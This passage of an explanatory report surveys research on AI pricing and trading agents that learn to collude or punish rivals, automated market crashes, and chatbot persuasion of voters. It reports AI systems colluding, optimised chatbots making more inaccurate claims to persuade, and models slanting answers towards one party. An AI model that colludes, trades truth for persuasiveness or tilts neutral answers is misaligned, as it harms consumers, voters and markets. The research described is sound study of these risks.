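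Suppose two firms both charge 1.81, and in a copy of the market one of them is made to charge 1.63. If its rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the full cut, which counts as a response of 1. A response alone doesn't prove that anyone is enforcing a cartel, because even a firm that cares only about this period's profit will match part of a rival's cut. In this market, such a firm's response would be between 0.29 and 0.44. Tran and Yu therefore call a response enforcement only if it is stronger than that firm's would be and causes the firm that cut its price to lose money.

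The researchers checked the method on agents they had told to punish cheating, and it detected the punishment. In one version, the agents could see only the total orders in the market, and noise kept setting off false alarms. The two agents had supposedly agreed to order a combined 0.70 units for each unit of value, but they ordered 0.97.

The test's results for Q-learning programs that set prices agreed with earlier research. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) studied such programs in a simulated market where two firms repeatedly set prices and customers gradually move to the cheaper one. The programs learned to keep prices high and to punish a rival that undercut them. The researchers also forced programs to deviate, which gives stronger evidence about causes than high prices alone. When Tran and Yu did the same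 with their paired copies, the rival answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the firm that had cut first lost money. Other economists attribute the high prices to quirks of the learning process and dispute how much such responses can prove.

Q-learning programs that traded shares behaved differently. They held back almost as much as a cartel would, going 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, but when one cheated, its rival did not react, and the cheater gained 23% of a normal period's competitive profit. Tran and Yu also trained programs that cared only about the current period, so later punishment could not deter them. These held back even more. The restraint disappeared when the programs' updates also covered orders they had not placed. These results are good evidence that the programs held back because they had never unlearned what bad luck had taught them.

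This result comes closer to confirming half of Dou and colleagues' theory than to refuting it. The market that Tran and Yu describe has informed traders, noise traders and a market maker, but not the many inattentive investors that a price trigger requires. In such a market, Dou and colleagues also predict "artificial stupidity" at any level of noise. With a tenth of the usual noise, the rival did respond to cheating, but too weakly to make it unprofitable. So it seems that no one has yet independently tested the price trigger in the kind of market where it is supposed to work.

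### Language models as traders and sellers

A large language model is trained on a great deal of text about cartels and price wars, so it might collude without the millions of trials that a Q-table needs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that models such as GPT-4 kept prices above the competitive level when put in charge of pricing. As evidence that the risk of retaliation kept prices high, they cited the agents' written plans, the effect of planting a different plan, and a correlation between each firm's price and its rival's previous price.

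The correlation is weak evidence of punishment, because Tran and Yu found the same correlation when they instructed a language model to consider only the current period, which gave it no reason to punish anyone. They also tested nine pricing agents that had not been trained or instructed to punish. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so. It matched a 10% price cut in full, whereas a firm interested only in current profit would have matched about 37% of the cut. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but none besides GPT-5.2 retaliated.

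In the trading market, no untrained model punished rivals unless the researchers had told it to. None earned more than competitive profits, though some appeared to collude when judged only by the size of their orders. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, ordered between 0.80 and 0.93 units for each unit of value at three levels of noise. A competent trader would have ordered four times as much in the noisiest market as in the quietest. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, Qwen3-8B therefore scored −5.10 in the quietest market and 1.37 in the noisiest. A study of the noisiest market alone might have reported a cartel, even though the model was following the same rule of thumb in all three.

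Tran and Yu then trained small language models by reinforcement learning in the pricing market, against different rivals. One rival always copied the model's last price. The model learned to keep its price high, since any cut would come back at it. Another rival often undercut the high price, and the model learned to match those cuts. The researchers then paired each model with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit, but a 10% cut had opposite effects:

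| Trained against | Profit, compared with competition | Rival's response to a 10% cut | Result for the firm that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that copies its price | 1.50 times | None | Gains 0.39 of a period's competitive profit |
| A rival that undercuts it | 1.49 times | Matches it in full | Loses 0.18 of a period's competitive profit |

An authority with perfect data on prices and profits could not have told these pairs apart. In the first pair, each firm had learned to expect a punishment that its partner would never carry out. A firm that tried a lower price would have found this out and ended the arrangement. In the second pair, a firm that tried a lower price would have learned to keep its price high.

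The second result was also fragile. Only four of nine training runs produced pairs that made a 10% price cut unprofitable, and in two of the nine, the copies undercut each other into a price war. A cut of 5% or less was profitable even when the rival matched it. A deliberate price war would have stopped a rival from undercutting at all, but none of the language models learned this because they hardly ever tried one. In roughly 40,000 responses to an undercutting rival, each run of the main model tried it between 5 and 23 times. Q-learning programs, which try everything, found the strategy in 49 of 50 runs, with about thirty times as much experience. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the language model's training, it learned to use them, but mostly only in situations like those where it had been forced to.

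Language-model agents also seem to collude less when they differ from one another, a finding by Keppo and colleagues (2026) that Tran and Yu report. Dou and colleagues assume that every firm uses the same algorithm, so their results may overstate collusion among firms that use different ones. On this evidence, collusion would be a greater risk in a market where most firms buy their agents from one supplier than in one with many different systems.

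*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) found that sellers in simulated markets, where buyers and sellers both post prices, colluded more readily when they could exchange messages. Comparing markets with and without messages is a sound way to isolate the effect of communication. But sellers who discuss their prices are close to an ordinary cartel, so the result is weak evidence about collusion without an agreement. Proposing cooperation also does not always lead to enforcing it. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send one message per period, about four fifths of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no trader responded when another cheated.

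Tran and Yu warn against taking their results as evidence that real trading systems are safe. The models they trained were tiny by current standards, with at most 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their test forces an agent to cheat for only one period, so it could miss a rival that reacts only to repeated cheating. They also did not test leading models from companies other than OpenAI, or any model with the tools and long memories that commercial agents have.

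### From simulated markets to real ones

Goldstein considers the results of his own experiments "quite credible" as a guide to real financial markets. He argues that people may behave differently in a laboratory than in a real market because they know which one they are in, whereas AI agents "do not know the difference between the two".

A Q-learning program will update its table on a real exchange the same way it does in a simulation if it receives the same information and rewards, but a real exchange will not provide them. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, changing the amount of noise or the number of inattentive investors was enough to replace one cause of high profits with another. Nobody knows how much noise or how many inattentive investors a given real market has, and its participants keep changing their strategies.

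The length of training also matters. A program that makes one decision per second in a trading day of six and a half hours would need more than three years to reach 20 million decisions, the fewest that any of the simulations took to settle down. A program that makes a thousand decisions per second could get there within a day, so the problem is smaller for the fastest traders. Slower ones would have to learn in a simulator, which raises the same doubts about realism as for spoofing. In an earlier version of the first paper, Dou and colleagues called their study "qualitative and intended as a proof-of-concept demonstration", which seems a fairer description than Goldstein's. The simulations show that simple learning programs can end up with cartel-like profits, and under what conditions, but not how often this happens.

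Market data cannot yet fill the gap because, as Goldstein points out, researchers do not know which traders use which algorithms. The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), did not know which stations used pricing software either, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Profit margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only where they had competitors. In places with just two stations, margins rose only if both had apparently adopted it.

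If the software had only predicted demand better, stations with no competitors should also have gained, as should stations whose only rival still set prices by hand. The pattern suggests instead that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show how. The two programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or to expect punishment that would never have come, like the first pair of language models above. The owners may also have chosen settings that avoided price wars. To find out, somebody would have to make one station cut its price and see how the other responded, ideally with access to the software.

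A cartel is also easier to sustain among petrol stations than on a stock exchange. A station manager can read a rival's price off a sign across the road, just as each firm could see the other's price in the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated. Share traders usually have to guess what their rivals did from the share price, which random orders also move. The German evidence is therefore more relevant to companies that set prices for customers than to companies that trade shares.

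## How fast or similar systems can turn a small shock into a crash

Spoofers and cartels move prices for their own gain. But a market can crash even when every trader is honest and every program does what its owner wanted, because the programs react to one another's sales. This has happened with software much simpler than today's AI.

### Perrow's theory of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their staff are, because they combine two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that parts are linked so directly that a failure spreads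 before anyone can step in.

An electronic market is both complex and tightly coupled. It is complex because thousands of firms run programs they keep secret from each other, and tightly coupled because all of these programs can react to the same price within a fraction of a second. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can wait a week. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so if it breaks, the water arrives quickly but its source is obvious.

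Perrow saw no easy way to manage a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, because staff would need to carry out fixed procedures immediately but also be able to stop, think and improvise. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley disagreed that accidents were inevitable. They pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem both complex and tightly coupled but have had very few disasters. Coupling is also hard to measure, and it is tempting to call a system tightly coupled only after it has failed. Perrow's theory is therefore more useful for suggesting what to look for than for predicting when a market will crash.

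### How a falling price feeds itself

Suppose bad news lowers a share price by 1%. Many funds have models that reduce their holdings when prices fall or become more volatile. Their sales lower the price again, which leads the same models to sell more. If each 1% fall causes enough selling to lower the price by another k%, the total fall is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k) per cent

The 1% shock becomes a 2% fall if k is 0.5 and a 10% fall if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until something else interrupts the selling, such as bargain hunters or a halt in trading.

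Similar models make k larger. If half of the funds would buy after a fall, their orders would cancel out much of the selling, but if all the funds use the same model, they sell together and none of them buys. Fast systems can also complete many rounds of selling before slower investors notice that the shares have become cheap and start buying. Liquidity tends to shrink during a fall, because market makers who have just lost money, or who suspect that the sellers know something, offer to buy fewer shares. Each sale then moves the price further, which raises k.

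This loop does not require AI. In 1987 many American institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy that required them to sell as the market fell. The Dow Jones index lost 22.6% on 19 October that year, and the presidential task force that investigated the crash blamed this selling for part of the fall. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described hedge funds that use borrowed money to trade several countries' government bonds in similar ways to one another. Market intelligence suggested that these funds had added to a fall in French bond prices by reducing their positions. Other markets were little affected, and the Bank did not attribute the episode to AI.

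### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented crash among automated traders happened in the E-mini, a futures contract that lets people bet on or insure against moves in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

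Markets had been falling all day because of worries about Greek government debt, and the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had dropped by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to make up 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes. The same company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of an earlier sale, when its methods considered price and time as well as volume.

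Linking sales to volume is sensible if high volume means that many people want to buy, but that afternoon it did not. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts and began to resell them at about 2:41. Few other buyers remained, so the fast traders sold mostly to each other. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The fund's program counted these trades as volume and sold faster. The E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

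At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange ended the fall in the E-mini by stopping trading for five seconds. Some buyers came back during the pause, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. Disorder in individual shares continued until about 3 p.m. Many firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved strangely, so that staff could check for errors. This was prudent for each firm, but together the pauses made the disorder worse by leaving some shares with almost no serious bids or offers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, with some shares selling for a penny and others for $100,000.

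In *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (2017), Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun examined every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before it. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that these accounts did not change their trading pattern as the price fell. They still held small positions for short periods. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The programs did not need to malfunction to do this, because a trading pattern that was harmless on a normal day became harmful when somebody had to hold a very large number of contracts for more than a few seconds.

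CME Group, which runs the exchange, objected to the emphasis on the mutual fund company, noting that the company's sales made up less than 9% of volume while its program was running. But much of that volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts among themselves. According to the regulators' staff, investors who were not simply trading in and out sold, as a group, about 30,000 more contracts than they bought between 2:32 and 2:45, and the fund's program alone sold 35,000, enough to account for the whole gap.

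Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, was also manipulating the market that day. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. American authorities calculated that his false sell orders on 6 May were worth between $170 million and $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders for the E-mini, and they accused him of contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers. But he had used the same methods on many other days without a crash, and he cancelled the false orders at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017) that it was highly unlikely his spoofing had caused the crash. Nobody has established his exact share of the blame, but the evidence best supports a small contribution in a market that was already short of buyers.

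### One firm's faulty software

Knight Capital, one of the largest American market makers, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm traces the loss to a routine software update. A technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that handled customers' orders and missed the last one. The new code reused a switch that had turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When customers' orders arrived, the eighth server ran the old function, which could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the market. It turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks.

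Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff looked for the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and these servers then started running the old function too. The repair made things worse because the people in charge did not understand how two pieces of software were connected and had only minutes to work it out.

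Some stock prices moved by more than 10%, but the overall market did not crash. Knight bore the loss and needed rescue money from other financial firms within days.

The programs involved in the Flash Crash and Knight's loss followed rules that people had written and that investigators could read afterwards. None of them was a modern learning system, so these cases show that speed and coupling are dangerous even without learning. The evidence on whether learning systems would make such episodes more or less likely comes from experiments.

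### A run on a simulated fund

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI investors decide, as people do when a fund looks shaky, whether to withdraw their money at once or leave it in and hope that the others stayed in too. Withdrawals hurt those who stay, because the fund has to sell assets quickly at poor prices.

The simulated fund had 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw. Anyone who withdrew received 1. To pay out each 1, the fund had to sell assets worth 1.25. An investor who stayed received:

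2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here W is the number of investors who withdraw, and θ (theta) is the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1. With θ at 0.6, the formula gives these results:

| Other investors who withdraw | Payment for staying | Payment for withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

An investor should therefore stay if fewer than 20 others will leave, and leave if more than 20 will. If everyone expects the others to stay, they all stay and earn 1.20, but if everyone expects a run, they all withdraw even though the fund is sound. Whatever the others do, withdrawing is best if θ is below 0.5, and staying is best if θ is above about 0.77.

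The economists first used Q-learning programs trained for 500,000 rounds. All of them withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was higher. This is the best strategy for an investor who expects each of the others to decide by tossing a coin.

Next, the economists added a risk of default. The fund now earned 2 per unit with probability θ and nothing otherwise, instead of a certain 2θ. The average return was the same, so in theory the programs should have behaved as before. But they withdrew much more, and switched from mass withdrawals to staying only when θ was around 0.85. They were leaving funds in which staying would have earned more on average even if everyone else had left.

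The Q-learning update explains why. Suppose a fund has θ at 0.8 and all the investors are staying, so a program's entry for staying is close to the true average of 1.6. The learning rate is 0.1, so each default cuts the entry by a tenth, and five in a row bring it to about 0.94, below the guaranteed payoff of 1 for withdrawing. This happens only about once in 3,000 sequences of five rounds, but the programs play for a very long time. After a program switches to withdrawing, it updates its entry for staying only when it experiments, which it does less and less often. As the others also leave, the true average for staying drops to about 1.05, and a single default is then enough to push a correct estimate below 1.

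Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. It is closely related to the "artificial stupidity" of the trading programs that learned from bad luck to place small orders. Small orders earned those programs more, but the programs withdrawing from the fund lost money, and a real fund would also have had to sell its assets while prices were falling. Making withdrawal risky too, by letting the fund run out of cash before it had paid everyone, did not help. In that case, the programs kept withdrawing until θ was about 0.95.

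Small differences in what the programs knew made them act less alike. When there was no default risk and each program received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, they still withdrew more than the theory predicts, but many funds had only partial withdrawals. When there was default risk and the readings were accurate, the programs withdrew together at almost every level of θ.

The economists also tested R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each investor was a separate copy of the model, with the same instructions and randomness set to zero. Default risk made almost no difference to these investors because they compared average returns. In their written reasoning, they correctly calculated how many withdrawals would make staying invested a mistake.

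They had more trouble predicting each other. When the outcome could be either a run or no withdrawals at all, identical copies reached different conclusions. Some expected the others to choose what was best for everyone, while some prepared for the worst and withdrew. Tiny numerical differences in how the computers ran the model were enough to cause this split. But once each copy received its own noisy reading of θ, they all concluded that the others would withdraw if their readings fell below some cut-off, and their behaviour closely followed the theory.

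Language models therefore seem less prone to needless runs than Q-learners, but their behaviour is harder to predict when a prediction would be most useful. This conclusion rests on one model and a very simple fund. The standard instructions also gave the exact payment formula, which a real investor would have to guess. The Q-learners would probably have done better with more time to experiment.

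### Whether language models follow the crowd

Other experiments have found that language models copy other traders less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, repeated a laboratory test of herding with language models in place of people. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Herding means ignoring one's own clue to follow the earlier trades. The models relied on their own clues more than the human traders had, but they could also herd when copying was profitable and the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit.

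In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Thomas Henning, Colin Camerer and colleagues had language models trade an asset whose true value they could calculate. People in this kind of experiment often push the price far above that value until it collapses. The models mostly kept the price close to that value, and large bubbles were rare. Their strategies also varied less than people's.

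That last finding weakens the reassurance. A hundred copies of a careful analyst who never look at each other's trades are not herding in the sense of Hansen and Lee's experiment. But they may still all sell in the same minute because they have read the same news and drawn the same conclusion, and the price will fall as far as if they had copied each other. Identical models do not always act alike, as the copies of R1 showed, but those copies disagreed only when the right choice depended on guessing what others would do. When θ was very low, they all withdrew.

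### What the Bank of England expects

The Bank of England has worried about this kind of correlated selling since before agents became common in finance. In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall asked whether AI might harm financial stability. In April 2025 the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* described a possible future in which trading firms with advanced AI take increasingly similar positions, act alike under stress and so amplify shocks. The Bank did not claim that this had begun. Six months later Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

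The Bank of England's tone became more urgent in 2026. After Parliament's Treasury Committee accused it of waiting to see what happened, the Bank disagreed and told the committee that it was running scenarios and simulations, including tests for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

At a European Central Bank forum in Portugal on 30 June, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that AI agents could make markets more volatile under stress if they responded in similar ways to the same triggers, especially if their objectives had drifted from the original ones (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). She cited evidence that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this "could change quickly". She wanted authorities to ask whether the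 financial system as a whole could observe and contain what the agents did, as well as whether each firm used its models properly. She also raised the possibility of kill switches that could stop trading across a whole market. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* interpreted the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

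Hall's warning in November was broader than his evidence to Parliament a year earlier. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his argument that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Each possibility has some support from simulations or older crashes, but none is a report of something AI agents have done in a real market.

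The November *Financial Stability Report* came two weeks later. In its summary, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee wrote that AI agents had become more sophisticated since July and that "recent incidents" had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. The risks it described there were mainly cyberattacks, operational failures and the growing number of firms that depend on the same technology and suppliers. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee also considered how agents might speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if each agent did what its owner intended. The committee judged that firms so far made only limited use of agents in the functions on which the financial system depends.

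Project Logos may provide better evidence about herding. In this project, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, put language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden said the work, which also involves Germany's Bundesbank, should help identify which features of an agent's design lead to herding. A particularly useful finding would be whether agents built on different companies' models still sell at the same moment. If they do, asking firms to use a wider range of suppliers would offer little protection.

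## How AI systems change what voters think and know

Byrd's trading program made money by writing posts that another trader believed. Voters also act on what they read, and AI systems now write some of it and rank much of the rest. A chatbot can argue for a candidate, a ranking program can fill a feed with one side's stories, and either can misinform voters about when or how to vote. Researchers have measured all of these effects, but mostly in experiments far more controlled than an election campaign.

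### Conversations that change minds

The best-known experiments on AI persuasion about candidates took place around three real elections and appeared in *Nature* in December 2025 (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates, and asked for the participant's views before and after the chat. They told the chatbots to be polite and stick to facts. In the American experiment, each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*), which took about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025, *Artificial intelligence*).

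Two months before the 2024 election, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Donald Trump. The larger shift was about four times the effect of television-style advertisements that researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opponents of the candidate they supported by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to move because nearly all already had firm opinions about Trump. A month after the American chats, about a third of the effect remained.

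A shift of 3.9 points on this scale does not mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote, because only people near the middle change sides. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) gives figures that are closer to a count of changed votes. About 1 in 25 Americans said the chat had changed them from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting that candidate, as did about 1 in 10 people in Canada and Poland.

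In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared different chatbots to find out what makes them persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Each model argued for a position the researchers had chosen, using one of eight strategies. The researchers measured its effect as the difference in final opinions between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

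Much of what people fear about political AI made little difference to how persuasive it was. Giving the model personal information about the user, such as age, party and reasons for their current opinion, added only about 0.4 points to the effect. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked better than telling it to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values. Asking for facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

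The number of facts seems to explain much of the difference. On average, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Similarly, in one trial by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, persuasiveness dropped by about half when the chatbot was told not to use facts and evidence.

### Why persuasive chatbots were less accurate

An AI fact-checker, which the researchers had compared with professional human fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims in the British study as accurate. But accuracy fell in the most persuasive settings. When the researchers asked the newer version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

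Models also became more persuasive and less accurate when Hackenburg and colleagues optimised them for persuasion directly. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. For open models, which anyone can download and modify, this added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. One small model that could run on a laptop became about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. Nobody had asked for false claims, but the reward model scored replies only on predicted persuasion, regardless of whether they were true.

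In a separate test, the researchers told a large model to make up information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that the chatbots did not win people over by lying. David Rand, a senior author on both the British study and the one on candidates, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. If he is right, a developer could remove the false claims without making the chatbot much less persuasive, as long as enough true ones remained.

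The researchers also estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the most persuasive model, strategy and training. It would shift opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of them would be inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average setting.

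In the election experiments, chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those for left-leaning candidates in all three countries, although both had the same instruction to stick to facts. Waldron reports that politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the accuracy ratings. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, connected the result to earlier findings that right-leaning users share more inaccurate information on social media. This connection is a reasonable guess because language models learn from text people have written, but the experiments did not test it.

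### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Comparing a chatbot with an advertisement doesn't show whether it would persuade voters better than a good human campaigner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that compared leading models with increasingly skilled people. Participants chatted by text about one of ten British policy questions and did not know whether their partner was human. The skilled people included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the questions, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

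| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. It helped a little, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Limiting the AI to human length and speed made a much bigger difference. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

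The AI's advantage was that it could answer every objection with a page of evidence, which is less mysterious than "superhuman persuasion" suggests. Any special insight it had into people gave it no edge over the debaters under the speed limit. Participants were also poor at judging the evidence. Whether they thought a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

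In the last experiment, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because participants gave up real money, though not much.

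The effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither group of fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation. A single chat in spring would therefore do little to affect a November election, but one in the last week could still matter. Chatbot users tend to come back, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

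### Rankings and feeds

Every chatbot in these experiments was instructed to persuade, so the experiments are evidence about what a campaign or government could do on purpose. An AI system can also influence voters by deciding which information they see first, even if it doesn't argue for anyone.

In an early study, *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave undecided voters a mock search engine with real web pages about two candidates. Everyone could read the same pages, but in some groups the pages that favoured one candidate came first. Across five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, these rankings shifted voters' preferences by 20% or more, and many people did not notice the bias. This percentage is the growth in a candidate's support, so a rise from 50 supporters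 to 60 in a group of 100 counts as 20%. Some of the largest effects were among Californians choosing between Australian politicians they knew little about. Voters who have heard about both candidates for months should be harder to sway.

More recent experiments have used the feed of the social network X, where a program ranks posts by how likely each user is to respond to them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine, but their party loyalty did not change. The ranked feed showed more posts by conservative activists and fewer by traditional news organisations.

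Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards, so these accounts also appeared in the chronological feed. This may help explain why Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political attitudes when they moved Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 election. Such an experiment measures the effect of leaving a ranked feed and can miss effects the feed had already had in earlier years.

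Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reranked X users' feeds without the company's help in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users. After ten days during the 2024 campaign, users who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. A change in how people feel about the other party may not change how they vote.

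These feeds bear on unrequested influence more directly than the persuasion experiments do. A program that predicts which posts people will respond to can favour one side simply because that side's posts get more responses. The X experiment could not show whether its result arose this way or because somebody at the company wanted it. X has also changed its ranking system since 2023.

People can also exploit a ranking program. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election, in which Călin Georgescu had unexpectedly come first. The ruling came after intelligence documents described coordinated TikTok accounts that had pushed his videos to a large audience. Nobody has established how many votes this won him.

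### Slant in ordinary answers

A chatbot may favour one side even if its developer tells it to be neutral and its user only wants information. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with GPT-4, Claude 3 or Llama 3, over five exchanges. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone, but the Democratic candidate's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Earlier tests in the study had shown that these and other models leaned towards the Democratic candidate.

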